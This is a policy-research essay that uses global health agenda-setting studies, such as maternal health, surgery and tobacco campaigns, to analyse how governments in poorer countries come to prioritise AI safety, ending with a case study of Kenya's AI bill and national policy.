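In *A social explanation for the rise and fall of global health issues*, Shiffman (2009) himself objected that the list of 11 factors has no theoretical grounding and does not show which factors matter most. He proposed that three might be primary: the policy community, its ideas, and the institutions that keep those ideas in circulation. In the early 2000s, AIDS received more than a third of major donors' health funding but accounted for about 5% of death and illness in LMICs. Pneumonia and diarrhoeal diseases killed millions each year and received little funding. Shiffman inferred that the link between the harm a problem does and the attention it gets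 "may be loose" and always depends on how people interpret the harm.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that attention simply follows severity. They do not show that framing made the difference, because AIDS also had activists, dedicated organisations and wealthy governments behind it. Shiffman offered the three-factor account as a proposal, and left open whether a problem needs to cause some minimum level of harm before anyone takes it seriously.

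### How researchers have used these theories

In her University of Washington doctoral dissertation, *Bridging the Research to Policy Gap for Effective engagement in policy agenda*, Danforth (2022) searched for research published since 2000 that used a framework or theory to explain how health issues reach the policy agenda. She and a colleague screened about 18,900 sources and kept 155 studies. These studies used 41 different frameworks, 18 of which appeared only in the article that introduced them.

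Danforth says that over two-thirds of the studies used either Kingdon's theory or the Shiffman and Smith framework. Her table lists 48 studies for Kingdon and 39 for Shiffman and Smith, which together make up only 56%. The share exceeds two-thirds only if it includes 17 more studies that used Shiffman's other frameworks. Either way, Kingdon's and Shiffman's work dominates the field, and Danforth suspects that the Shiffman and Smith framework is so popular partly because there are few alternatives.

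Sixty-eight of the studies dealt with low- and middle-income countries, and only one of those appeared before 2009. Twenty-two of the 68 used Kingdon's theory and 18 used the Shiffman and Smith framework, so research on poorer countries relies heavily on a theory based on American cases and a framework designed for global campaigns.

Danforth classed 135 of the 155 studies as descriptive, meaning that they used a framework to recount a past success or failure, or to assess how much priority an issue had at the time. She called another 17 "explanatory", meaning that they introduced a framework or set out the theory behind it. Only three, about 2%, used a framework in advance to guide a campaign and then looked for a rise in priority. Even that is a weak test without a comparison, since priority might have risen anyway.

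Danforth found that most researchers who use the Shiffman and Smith framework start by assuming that it is correct and suits their case. She warns of the risk of "finding only what one is looking for". *The Making of a New Medical Specialty*, a study of emergency medicine in India, illustrates this risk. The researchers tested the framework on this case because they already believed that the main determinants were present. Testing the framework on a case that researchers expect to fit can show that its vocabulary is usable, but is unlikely to expose a mistake in it.

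Researchers still use the 11 factors, for example in *Political prioritization of prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV and syphilis*, which compares Ghana, Mozambique and Sudan. No one seems to have applied Kingdon's theory or Shiffman's frameworks to how an LMIC government handles AI safety. The closest may be *New Global Governance Window*, an essay that draws on Kingdon to discuss the Global South's exclusion from AI governance, but it concerns worldwide rule-making rather than any one government's agenda. These theories therefore provide hypotheses about AI safety in LMICs, and how much to trust those hypotheses depends on how well the health research supports them.

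### More combinations than countries

Advocates would like to use these lists to decide what to do. Some at a 2007 event in Washington said the 11 factors worked as a diagnostic tool, according to the Center for Global Development's *Framing a Health Systems Movement?* (2007). But a diagnosis has to identify which missing factor is holding an issue back, and simple arithmetic shows why nobody can work that out from the existing studies.

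Suppose a researcher marks each of the 11 factors as present or absent. The number of possible combinations is 2 multiplied by itself 11 times:

2¹¹ = 2,048

The longer list of factors allows 2,048 combinations. If each of Danforth's 155 studies covered one case, and no two cases had the same combination, they would cover fewer than 8% of these. Her 68 LMIC studies would cover about 3%, and there are only about 130 LMICs in the world. Shiffman's nine factors allow 512 combinations, and he studied five countries. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations, so adding Walt and Gilson's two extra factors, conflict and history, to the longer list raises its total to 8,192.

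A single successful case cannot show which factors a government needs in order to prioritise AI safety. If a government did so with all 11 factors in place, it might have needed only a champion, a champion and a policy window, or every factor except civil society. The case is consistent with any of the 2,047 possible sets of one or more factors being the required one. It is also consistent with none of the 11 mattering and the government acting for another reason, such as the president having read an alarming book.

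If each of the 11 factors added a fixed amount of priority regardless of the others, 12 well-chosen and perfectly measured cases could in principle separate their effects, with 11 for the factors and one for the starting level. A study would then not need a country for every combination. Real research falls well short of these conditions. Shiffman and Smith expect the factors to interact, and think that different combinations may lead to success. Factors also tend to occur together. For instance, a country with a lively civil society is more likely to have trustworthy statistics, so the cases that would separate the two are rare. Most factors also vary by degree, which a yes-or-no mark hides.

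### Choosing cases by their outcome

Researchers tend to study causes that succeeded, or failed causes they care about. Danforth notes that much of the literature assesses the standing of the author's favourite health issue. This creates a selection bias that adding more cases of the same kind will not correct.

A researcher who studies only governments that have made AI safety a priority cannot tell whether having a political champion helped. Suppose ten governments have made it a priority, eight of them with a champion, and ten others have not. The researcher will find champions in 80% of the successes and may well recommend finding one. If eight of the other ten governments also had a champion, having one made no visible difference. If only one of them did, the recommendation looks much better.

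To find support for his nine factors, Shiffman compared them with the findings of *Millions Saved*, a book about successful large health programmes by Ruth Levine and a working group. Six of the nine appeared there too, a similarity he called striking. But the book covers only successes, so the overlap cannot show whether failed programmes lacked those six factors. His own five countries are better evidence because they included failures too.

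### What better designs can repair

Walt, Shiffman and colleagues observed in *‘Doing’ health policy analysis* (2008) that scholars had often argued for studying health policy but had paid much less attention to how to do it. Two methods can partly address this gap.

Process tracing involves reconstructing the order of events in a case and checking each suspected cause against it. In Belmara, a donor might claim that its workshop put the testing bill on the agenda, while journalists credit the audit. Suppose cabinet papers show that the minister asked for the bill in February, the audit came out in April and the workshop was in May. Neither the audit nor the workshop can have prompted her request, though either may have helped the bill to pass. A memo in which she cites her mother's lost pension would suggest a cause that neither the donor nor the journalists had named.

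The method depends on good records and honest interviewees. For their study of safe motherhood, Shiffman and Smith interviewed 23 people central to the campaign, including most of its founders, and read more than 70 documents. People who have spent years on a campaign may overestimate what campaigners can achieve. Shiffman and Smith acknowledge that they could not easily rule out other influences or judge how much each factor had contributed. Tracing a single case can rule out some possible causes, but it can seldom show what would have happened without the one that remains.

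Matched comparison addresses that problem by comparing two cases that are alike in most ways but had different results. *Setting the global health agenda* (Smith and Shiffman, 2016) compares maternal survival with newborn survival. Mothers and newborns are both at risk around birth, and good care during labour can save both. Maternal survival became a global priority two decades before newborn survival, even though more newborns die and there are cost-effective ways to save them. Severity and the availability of effective interventions therefore cannot explain the order by themselves, which a description of either issue alone could not have shown.

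*The emergence and effectiveness of global health networks* (Shiffman, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) makes a wider but less controlled comparison, covering the networks working on tobacco, alcohol, maternal deaths, newborn deaths, tuberculosis and pneumonia. It concludes that networks matter, especially for how people understand a problem and its solutions, but are only one of many influences on the priority a problem receives. Both comparisons concern global attention, and a national government might respond to different influences.

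For AI safety, a researcher could start by comparing Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. These neighbours are both lower-middle-income countries and major cocoa exporters with detailed AI strategies, but Iluobe and Selvan rated Ghana's much higher on safety. The match is imperfect because the countries have different official languages and legal traditions, which may affect whose advice their officials read. The researcher would therefore also need to trace who drafted or cut the passages on risk in both countries, and what those people had read or heard beforehand.

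## What has moved these governments on other problems?

Health researchers have already compared governments in the way that Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire could be compared on AI. Their cases suggest that a government is more likely to act when people inside the country agree on what they want and can reach ministers regularly. Foreign money and campaigns often helped, but some governments that received both still neglected the problem. The studies are small, and several of the researchers wanted the problem they studied to get more attention.

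### One foreign campaign, five different results

Shiffman's study of maternal deaths covers Guatemala, Honduras, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, whose governments all faced much the same outside pressure. A 1987 conference in Nairobi launched a worldwide effort to halve these deaths by 2000 and helped start national campaigns in all five countries. The World Bank, the American aid agency USAID, the UN's population fund and the World Health Organization (WHO) gave all five substantial money and technical help. Yet reducing maternal deaths ended up a very high priority in Honduras and a low one in Guatemala and Nigeria. Factors common to all five countries cannot explain this difference, though they may have been necessary everywhere.

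The unity of local advocates fits the results better. In Honduras and Indonesia, the doctors, officials and others who worked on maternal health united to press their governments to act. In Guatemala and Nigeria they struggled to do so. Guatemala was richer than Honduras, donors gave it a lot of help, and studies there revealed far more deaths than people had expected. Similar studies helped start national efforts in both countries, but only Honduras went on to give the issue high priority. However, unity may partly result from priority, since people agree more easily when a government is ready to pay for what they agree on.

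In Indonesia, Shiffman gives Abdullah Cholil, the assistant minister for women's roles, much of the credit for making maternal deaths a priority. Alarmed by the high rate of maternal deaths reported in a 1994 survey, Cholil devised a national campaign, persuaded President Suharto to take a direct part in it and obtained extra money. But Suharto had already given the main speech at the country's first national seminar on the subject in 1988, and the government had begun placing midwives in villages in 1989. Cholil and the survey can therefore help explain why the issue became a higher priority, but not why Suharto first took an interest. Shiffman thinks the plan for village midwives, which eventually covered nearly all of Indonesia's 68,000 villages, was crucial in winning Suharto over.

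Democracy had opposite effects in Indonesia and Nigeria. In Indonesia, Suharto's authoritarian state had made local governments follow his priorities. After he fell in 1998, power and money passed to the districts, and the health ministry could no longer direct them. In Nigeria, the end of military rule in 1999 gave advocates room to press a government that had largely ignored them. But local leaders could still avoid acting, because they had no local data and could say that nobody had shown them a problem.

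India had about a quarter of the world's maternal deaths, and the scale of the problem was clear for years before the government made reducing them a priority in 2005, according to *State of political priority for safe motherhood in India* (2007). Population control, child deaths and polio had taken precedence. By 2005 there was evidence that the maternal death rate had stopped falling and that existing programmes were not working, and officials and donors agreed on a strategy that year.

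Shiffman concludes that foreign donors rarely have the legitimacy or the skill to advance a cause in another country's politics, and that local officials and politicians usually have to do it. His five cases support this, but they may not be typical because he chose countries that already interested researchers.

### Surgeons with a way into the ministry

Conditions that surgery can treat kill about 16.9 million people a year, over four times as many as HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria together. Most poorer countries nonetheless give surgery very low priority. In *Prioritizing Surgical Care on National Health Agendas*, Dare, Lee and colleagues (2016) used process tracing to find out why Papua New Guinea had given surgery higher priority than Uganda and Sierra Leone had. They report 74 interviews, although the figures for the three countries (29, 32 and 12) add up to 73.

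Papua New Guinea had 12 of its own surgeons in 1990 and 90 in 2015, with at least one in every provincial hospital. Many of the people interviewed credited David Watters, a surgeon who headed surgery at the national university from 1992 to 2000. He arranged a partnership between the Australian aid agency and the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons to train surgeons locally. The partnership began in 1994 and had brought in about US$20 million by the time of the study. The new surgeons formed a close network and elected a chief surgeon, who represented them from a post in the health department. Foreign money helped create the group that later lobbied the government, and the government also paid for surgery from its own budget.

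Uganda also had a chief surgeon. Francis Omaswa held the post from 1992 to 1999 and led reforms that set up district health centres able to do basic operations. The ministry abolished the post when it reorganised in 1999, and over the next 15 years surgery largely disappeared from the national agenda. Respected surgeons still held influential jobs but did little for surgery in them, and one said that few doctors cared whether their professional association existed. This change within one country is better evidence of the post's effect than a comparison between Uganda and Papua New Guinea, which differ in many ways. But the UN adopted its Millennium Development Goals in 2000, and donors turned to the diseases and deaths that the goals named, so the loss of the post and the new goals could each have pushed surgery aside.

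Sierra Leone had only about ten surgeons, most of them close to retirement, and years of requests to the ministry for a training programme had failed. Early in 2014, senior surgeons and their foreign partners appealed to the president three times, and pointed out that neighbouring Liberia had started one. The president took a personal interest and quickly found resources. One interviewee said that a president "is able to knock heads together". Then Ebola broke out, and the government put its commitments on hold.

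Publishing good data was not enough to change policy. A national survey published in *The Lancet* in 2012 estimated that 25% of Sierra Leoneans had a condition needing surgery, but neither policymakers nor local surgeons knew about the survey. In Papua New Guinea, by contrast, surgeons count their own operations and regularly take the figures to the health department. Politicians attended international surgical conferences in Kampala in 2008 and Freetown in 2014, but the conferences did not change policy in Uganda or Sierra Leone.

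Ugandan surgeons also tried presenting their cause in several ways, including as part of primary care and as a way to meet the Millennium Development Goals, but none worked. Surgeons in Papua New Guinea had more success with a narrow focus on injuries, a leading cause of death among younger adults there. They did this without a grassroots campaign for surgery, which none of the three countries had.

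Money is a rival explanation, since Papua New Guinea's income per person was US$2,108, about three times that of either of the other countries. But its total health spending per person (US$94) was almost the same as Sierra Leone's (US$96), so its surgeons did not simply benefit from a larger health budget. Sierra Leone also lost many of its surgeons during its civil war of 1991 to 2002, which left few people to lobby for surgery. Papua New Guinea's success is only relative, since its public hospitals performed about 450 general operations per 100,000 people in 2015, against an international target of 5,000.

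The interviewers were surgeons or surgical trainees who thought that surgery deserved more priority. They may have been quick to believe that surgery gains priority when surgeons are well organised, and the surgeons they interviewed had reason to agree. Still, Dare and colleagues summarise research on newborn deaths in Bolivia, Nepal and Malawi that supports a similar conclusion. Advocates there did better when they had both local and foreign allies, offered solutions that had worked in poor countries, and tied their cause to something the government already cared about.

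In *Understanding effective approaches to addressing the common challenges*, Gausman, Langer and Jolivet (2023) studied such alliances from the inside by speaking to 20 members of national maternal health networks in Bangladesh, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. They asked the members about their strengths, which is a reasonable way to learn how a network operates but cannot show whether a government would have acted without one.

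### How much money is enough?

A pregnant woman with HIV or syphilis can pass it to her baby, and testing and treatment can usually prevent this. *Political prioritization of prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV and syphilis* rates prevention as a higher political priority in Ghana and Mozambique than in Sudan. The researchers reviewed 58 documents and did no interviews. They attribute the difference to united advocates, persuasive framing, political commitment, reliable data and donor support, all of which they judge weaker in Sudan.

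Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation for some of it:

| | Ghana | Mozambique | Sudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention budget | US$1.94 million (2020) | US$22.1 million (2014) | US$448,000 (2013) |
| Population | 33.8 million | 33.6 million | 50 million |
| Pregnant women with HIV | 2% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Pregnant women tested for HIV | 88% | 99% | 6% |

HIV was ten times as common among pregnant women in Ghana as in Sudan, and 35 times as common in Mozambique. A fair comparison of the budgets has to allow for this. One rough way is to divide each budget by the population, and then by the share of pregnant women with HIV:

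Ghana: 1.94 million ÷ 33.8 million ÷ 0.02 ≈ 2.9

Mozambique: 22.1 million ÷ 33.6 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ 9.4

Sudan: 448,000 ÷ 50 million ÷ 0.002 ≈ 4.5

By these numbers, Sudan spent more per infected pregnant woman than Ghana did, if their birth rates are similar. The comparison is crude, because the budgets come from different years and also had to cover testing women without HIV. But it does not look as if one government neglected a problem that the other took seriously.

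The ranking also depends on a figure that experts dispute. The 0.2% for Sudan comes from a 2019 survey at only 37 sites, while a 2018 analysis of several studies put it at 1.4%. With the higher figure, Sudan's number falls from 4.5 to about 0.6, less than a quarter of Ghana's. Sudan's spending could seem sensible if the lower estimate is right, especially as the World Bank had advised it to concentrate on high-risk groups, but there is good reason to call it neglect if the higher one is. Very few pregnant women in Sudan were getting a test in either case.

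Mozambique's large budget is also weak evidence of its government's priorities. The American HIV programme PEPFAR paid 75% of it, and the Global Fund, an international health fund, paid 10%. At most 15%, or about US$3.3 million, could have come from Mozambique's treasury.

All three countries had a prominent champion, because their first ladies belonged to an African organisation that campaigned on HIV. The researchers credit Sudan's first lady with increasing the number of prevention sites from 27 in 2009 to 70 in 2011. But she launched her campaign after a meeting in 2011, so much of the increase had probably happened already. The additional sites also brought no real rise in the share of women using the services. The study calls Ghana's health information system robust, but it reports that 112% of pregnant women with syphilis received treatment, which casts some doubt on the data.

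### Support that stalled

Danforth studied an issue in Malawi that gained priority and then lost it within a few months. Malawi has an official list of essential health services, which officials began revising in 2019. They considered adding tertiary care, the specialised treatment that only the largest hospitals provide. Danforth interviewed nine people, gathered about 90 documents and sat in on planning meetings.

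Tertiary care had growing support from surgeons, some backing from planners in the health ministry, and new research on treatments that poorer countries could afford. Where the usual cost data were missing, the ministry used a different scoring method to compare the options. In March 2022, officials presented a draft health strategy that included tertiary care. The central bank then devalued the currency by 25%, and aid was falling because donors were worried about corruption. The ministry removed tertiary care before it finished the strategy in November. Danforth's text dates the devaluation to May and her timeline dates it to August, but both fall between the draft and the final version.

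The devaluation forced the ministry to cut something, and donor funding helps explain why it cut tertiary care. Donor programmes for particular diseases, such as HIV and malaria, accounted for half of Malawi's health resources, and the ministry could not move that money to other uses. Three-quarters of the simpler services on the list were for conditions with a donor programme, while tertiary care had little such protection. Several people also told Danforth that missing data on costs and results were a main reason for leaving tertiary care out.

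Danforth names a united policy community as one of the causes with the strongest evidence. But she describes the people who cared about tertiary care as "notably fragmented" and reports no collective campaign. The case may show that fragmented supporters cannot defend a new item when money runs short, but it is not evidence that unity put the item on the agenda. Danforth was also helping the ministry with the revision, and could not interview senior politicians or major funders.

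Her other case is an electronic record that researchers in Uganda developed for patients with rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. The researchers had worked with officials for years, and the Uganda Heart Institute was well trusted. The health ministry and the national information technology authority both approved the software. The authority's review took 18 months, largely because the researchers planned to store patients' data abroad.

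Health workers liked the idea, but the software was slow to become part of normal care. Nobody had written instructions for using it in local clinics. The researchers designed and ran the training themselves, so local health offices did not learn to do it. Danforth separates what leaders say from the institutions they set up and the money they provide, and found much more talk than institutions or money. The evidence is thin, however. She had no interviews with national policymakers. Of her five new interviews, four were with researchers or technical advisers and one was with a district official, and the 32 earlier ones were with health workers. The software was also still part of a research study, so the ministry may have had good reason to wait for the results before spreading it.

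*Building on momentum from the global campaigns* credits international campaigns with drawing attention to stillbirths in Uganda, but notes that there is little data on whether countries carried out the campaigns' recommendations.

Crises can advance an issue as well as push it aside. *Crises are a perpetual restart*, which draws on 82 interviews in four conflict-affected African countries, describes crises that opened the way to reforms such as free maternal care. Local champions used these crises when their plans matched national priorities and international interest. Sierra Leone's Ebola outbreak halted the plan to train surgeons, but it also killed a fifth of the country's surgeons, which renewed interest in replacing them. A crisis probably helps a cause when leaders see it as part of the recovery, and hurts it when the two compete for the same money.

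### Problems with an industry opponent

Nobody profits from deaths in childbirth, whereas some companies would lose money from strict rules on AI. A research project on global health networks, which Shiffman and colleagues summarised in 2016, is a closer parallel because it includes tobacco and alcohol. It compared three pairs of similar problems, and in each pair the problem that received more attention did about as much harm as the other, or less. *Four Challenges That Global Health Networks Face* (Shiffman, 2017) added two more cases and compared how well campaigners had defined their problem, presented it to outsiders, found allies and organised themselves.

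Powerful companies sell both tobacco and alcohol, but only tobacco has a binding treaty, which governments adopted in 2003. Tobacco campaigners agreed that the industry was the source of the harm and refused to admit anyone who had contact with it. Their alliance grew from 60 organisations in 1999 to about 500. Between 2008 and 2010, the number of people protected by comprehensive smoke-free laws doubled to 787 million. The main alcohol alliance consisted largely of researchers from rich countries, and campaigners disagreed about whether alcohol was a matter of public health policy, individual behaviour or medicine. In 2010 governments adopted only a non-binding global strategy on alcohol, which Shiffman judges has had minimal effect on national priorities.

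Industry opposition therefore makes strong rules harder to get, but not impossible. It is less clear that the alcohol campaigners were to blame for their weaker results. Casswell (2017) replied in *Global Alcohol Harm Network* that alcohol companies had learnt from what happened to tobacco and had been very good at defining the problem in a way that suited them. If so, the companies caused some of the disagreement that Shiffman sees as a weakness of the campaign. Another reply, *State Support*, objects that Shiffman underplays the role of states. That is a fair point about the tobacco treaty, which governments had to negotiate and carry out.

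The campaigns against tuberculosis and pneumonia also differed, though neither faced a comparable industry opponent. Tuberculosis campaigners had a central partnership and a shared treatment strategy, which 180 countries were using by 2014. Pneumonia campaigners disagreed about whether to treat it as a separate issue or as part of child health, and their network fell apart and had to start again. Yet Shiffman reports that 192 countries had policies on a pneumonia vaccine by 2013, while other measures against the disease lagged. A remedy that is easy to adopt can evidently spread without a united campaign. Early childhood development is a similar exception. Its advocates quarrelled and had no clear leader, but more than 60 countries had policies on it.

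Rules on lead in paint would be a useful test outside health care. A legal limit on lead is much simpler than a rule on alcohol because lead is a known poison, laboratories can measure it in paint, and manufacturers can use other ingredients, although they may still object to the cost. Researchers could compare neighbouring countries that set a limit at different times, and check whether tests of local paint, a foreign campaign or the manufacturers' agreement came first. If governments acted soon after someone tested paint sold in their own country, that would suggest local evidence matters even when the danger has been widely known for decades.

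### What carries over to AI safety

No factor in these cases worked every time:

| Factor | Cases where it seems to have mattered | Cases where it was present without much success |
|---|---|---|
| United local advocates | Maternal health in Honduras and Indonesia; surgery in Papua New Guinea | HIV prevention in Sudan, where agreement on policy did not lead to delivery |
| Champion | Maternal health in Indonesia; surgical training in Sierra Leone, until Ebola | HIV prevention in Sudan; tertiary care in Malawi |
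| Advocates in official posts | Surgery in Papua New Guinea, and in Uganda until 1999 | Surgery in Uganda after 1999 |
| Foreign money and expertise | Surgery in Papua New Guinea; HIV prevention in Ghana and Mozambique | Maternal health in Guatemala and Nigeria |
| Credible figures | Maternal health in Honduras and Indonesia | Maternal health in Guatemala; surgery in Sierra Leone |
| Large planned events | Maternal health in all five countries, as a starting point | Surgery in Uganda and Sierra Leone |
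| Workable solution | Village midwives in Indonesia; pneumonia vaccine worldwide | Heart disease software in Uganda |
| Severe harm | HIV prevention in Mozambique | Maternal health in India before 2005; surgery in Uganda and Sierra Leone |
| Political change or crisis | Maternal health in Nigeria after 1999, though priority stayed low | Maternal health in Indonesia after 1998; tertiary care in Malawi |

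The lessons about how ministries work probably carry over best to AI safety, because they have little to do with medicine. A finance ministry that has to make sudden cuts is likely to drop a new AI safety office before a programme backed by a donor or an organised group. A government can approve a rule on testing welfare software and then give local offices no instructions for running the tests. A foreign report on AI risk may have as little effect as the survey of surgical need in Sierra Leone if no local official or expert takes it to a minister.

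The case for building a local profession applies less well to AI safety. Papua New Guinea already had a medical school and a few surgeons, and the purpose of surgeons was obvious. Most of these countries have no equivalent profession for AI safety. The people with relevant skills work in banks, universities, telecoms firms and data protection offices, and may not think of themselves as a group. Training could bring them together, but Papua New Guinea took 25 years to go from 12 surgeons to 90.

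Health donors have influence because they fund so much of a health ministry's work. A foundation that funds three posts in a digital ministry cannot expect the same influence.

The findings on solutions and data apply much more to deployment risk than to frontier risk. A ministry can test software before buying it, but no government can show voters a solution to loss of control over a very capable system in the way it can show them a village midwife. In that respect, loss of control is closer to disaster preparedness than to maternal health. Governments also have no agreed figures for frontier risk. The two estimates of HIV in Sudan differ by a factor of seven, and AI forecasts often differ by more, so an argument like the one over Sudan's budget would be far worse for frontier risk.

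Refusing all contact with the industry would have much greater drawbacks for AI policy than it did for tobacco control. Tobacco campaigners could shut the companies out because they did not need the companies' help to show that smoking kills or to get it banned in restaurants. But a regulator in a poorer country may be unable to learn what an advanced AI system can do unless the developer gives it access, and its government may also be hoping that the developer will open an office there.

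## Who inside a country pushes AI safety up or down the agenda?

People in the same government can have different reasons to care about AI safety. For example, a minister may hope that an AI developer will open a local office, while a regulator may need that developer's help to inspect a model. Legislators, judges, researchers, unions and companies also influence what the government does. The table lists what some of these actors usually want, what they control and what might lead them to press for safety. The entries are inferences from what people in each position stand to gain or lose, and individuals often don't fit them.

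| Actor | Usually wants | Controls | Might press for safety when... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Growth, popularity and standing abroad | Appointments and disputes between ministries | A scandal or summit makes inaction embarrassing |
| Digital ministry | Investment and wider use of technology | Drafts of strategies and bills | Distrust of AI slows its adoption |
| Finance ministry | Control of spending | The budget and the release of funds | Fraud or faulty software costs the state money |
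| Security agencies | Protection from attack, and surveillance tools | Cyber-defence and intelligence | AI strengthens hackers or hostile states |
| Regulators | A clear mandate and enough staff | Inspections, guidance and licences | AI does harm in the sector they supervise |
| Legislators | Achievements that voters notice | Bills, hearings and budget votes | Constituents complain |
| Researchers and civil society | Attention to the harms they work on | Evidence, drafting help and lawsuits | They have funding and access to officials |
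| Unions | Jobs, pay and legal rights | Members and strikes | AI threatens their members' work |
| Journalists | Stories that matter to their audience | Publicity | They can show who suffered and who was responsible |
| Local firms | Low costs and predictable rules | Local jobs | Customers demand tested products |
| Foreign technology companies | Customers and light regulation | Models, computing services and expert staff | Rules protect their reputation or hamper rivals |

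A digital minister can lose her job for failing to attract investment, but hardly anyone loses one for neglecting AI safety. Most of these people will therefore probably press for safety only when it also helps them with something else.

### Why it matters which ministry is in charge

If a president judges the digital ministry on investment and adoption, the ministry has a reason to see safety rules as an obstacle. The drawbacks of the rules appear quickly, for example when companies complain about paperwork, while the benefit is a harm that never happens. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that African AI strategies commonly prioritise economic diversification, skills and domestic technological capacity. These are roughly the priorities one would expect from ministries with these incentives.

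A security ministry would probably take AI-assisted hacking more seriously but might be less worried about surveillance, since the police and intelligence services often use it. Suppose Belmara's president moves responsibility for AI from the digital ministry to the interior ministry. The interior minister hires a team to protect the power grid from AI-assisted hackers. He also buys facial recognition cameras that nobody has tested on Belmaran faces, and drops the bill on welfare software because pensions are outside his remit. The government now gives more priority to a frontier risk and less to deployment risks.

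Some evidence comes from Ghana and Rwanda. *AI policies in Africa* (Kwarkye, 2025) summarises a study that mapped the two countries' AI policies and investigated how they came about. Kwarkye concludes that making AI policy is "profoundly political". In Ghana, the communications ministry held workshops with start-ups, academics, telecoms companies and public bodies. Rwanda developed its policy through consultations that included its ICT (information and communications technology) ministry, its space agency and foreign organisations.

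Rwanda's policy treats control of data as a matter of national security, which Kwarkye traces to the country's history of identity-based violence. Ghana's policy presents AI as a way to attract foreign investment. He calls Rwanda's attitude to the big technology powers "defensive" and Ghana's "accommodative".

Iluobe and Selvan gave Rwanda and Ghana identical safety ratings for both strategies and speeches, although Rwanda treats AI more as a security matter. This suggests that treating AI that way doesn't make a government more concerned about safety in general. But the ratings are coarse, and because ICT ministries were involved in both countries, the comparison tests how governments present AI more than which ministry runs it. Kwarkye's participant lists also don't show whose wording was kept.

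A better test would be to compare drafts, staff and budgets before and after a country moved responsibility for AI from one ministry to another under the same president.

Government documents also show a difference between what governments fund and what they only encourage. In *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing indices of countries' readiness for AI, then examined laws, strategies and other government initiatives in Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. They chose countries at different stages of development that had received less attention from researchers. They mainly conclude that the indices underrate African states, partly because an indicator in the best-known index scores missing data as zero.

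Two of the cases are relevant here, although they concern readiness to use AI rather than safety. Egypt's AI strategy set aside US$318 million for digital transformation projects, while its 2023 charter on responsible AI offered guidelines. Diallo and colleagues say that 44% of Angolan citizens lack clean water, and argue that the country's dependence on oil draws money and legislators' attention away from the digital economy. Dependence on an industry can therefore keep AI off the agenda even if that industry doesn't lobby about it.

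Kenya's recent attempts to regulate AI have left a fuller public record of who argued for each policy and who opposed it.

### Kenya: a senator, a ministry and a court

In September 2023, Kenya's President William Ruto directed the ICT ministry to develop comprehensive AI legislation, as Diallo and colleagues recount. He wanted the law to make the country's digital economy more competitive and to encourage responsible use of AI. Three years later, Kenya still had no AI law.

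Ruto also has a special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, who represents Kenya in international AI discussions. In 2024 Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, calls this an encouraging first step but says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. It is unclear who in the government proposed joining. Membership is better evidence of diplomatic interest than of priority at home, because an envoy can attend meetings abroad without a vote in parliament or much money.

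Kenya's ICT ministry began work on a national AI policy in late 2025. It appointed a technical committee of academics, officials, campaigners and people from start-ups, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy*. The British High Commission financed the process, and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy organisation, was the ministry's main partner in running it. Committee members were to contribute expertise on several subjects, including AI safety.

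Orembo, who sits on this committee, accepts that loss of control, AI-assisted weapons and similar dangers deserve attention, but argues that ordinary systems already threaten more people's livelihoods in countries with weak institutions. Her examples include credit-scoring software that excludes informal workers and automated welfare systems that allow no appeal. If other members agree with her, the policy will probably focus on deployment risk.

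Meanwhile Karen Nyamu, a senator nominated by her party, had separately sponsored an Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026. "We can't be consumers of AI without regulating it," she said, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* She was worried about AI-generated content, job losses and the use of people's images and voices without their control.

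The bill would have created an AI commissioner with powers to register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. The president would have chosen the commissioner from three candidates picked by the Public Service Commission, subject to parliament's approval, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026). An authority would have set standards and let start-ups test products under supervision, and an advisory committee would have watched for new risks. Companies would also have had to assess the effects on workers of AI systems likely to affect employment.

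On 7 October, the Senate's ICT committee recommended that the bill not proceed. Reports of its decision emphasise different reasons. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, stresses the burden on local developers. Fines could reach 5 million shillings (about US$39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences, including harmful deepfakes, carried up to two years in prison. A flat fine of that size could put a small start-up out of business but would barely affect a multinational.

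iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* instead stresses timing. Many public submissions called the bill premature without a national framework, and the ICT ministry told the committee that its own policy was almost ready. If the committee's main worry had been the fines, it could have proposed lower ones. Its advice to stop altogether fits the argument about timing better, though it may well have believed both.

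The ministry and KICTANet also had a stake in the rival process. In August, KICTANet had questioned whether there had been enough consultation on Nyamu's bill and said, "We should not rush to pass it in its current form." The objection may have been fair. A legal analysis on the University of Nairobi's website, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), also found that the new commissioner's work would overlap with that of existing regulators. Still, people who wanted AI rules ended up on opposite sides. Kenya's advocates of AI regulation had nothing comparable to the one elected representative that surgeons in Papua New Guinea had in the health department.

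The committee's recommendation did not bind the Senate, which listed the bill for a second reading on 26 November but had not published the outcome by 1 December. The ministry had missed its target of finishing its policy by June, and published a draft for comment in July. The draft proposed a national council on AI and a duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The council's remit would include foreign systems whose outputs people use in Kenya.

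Other parts of the Kenyan state have started to address AI without a new law. The data protection commissioner drafted guidance on applying the existing data protection law to AI, and the central bank drafted guidelines that ask banks to consider bias and whether they can explain an AI system's decisions. Both bodies already have staff and legal powers, so they may affect how Kenyan companies use AI sooner than a commissioner created by a new law could. Neither body is likely to do much about frontier risk.

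In July Kenya's cabinet set up a standing committee to drive the AI strategy and coordinate policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). The committee could settle the rivalry between institutions, but it cannot do much without money. Capital FM reports that the national AI strategy would cost about 152 billion shillings (roughly US$1.2 billion) over five years, and that the 2026/27 budget had no dedicated line for it. On the evidence so far, Kenya's leaders have expressed concern about AI's risks, but the country has not passed the policy and resources tests.

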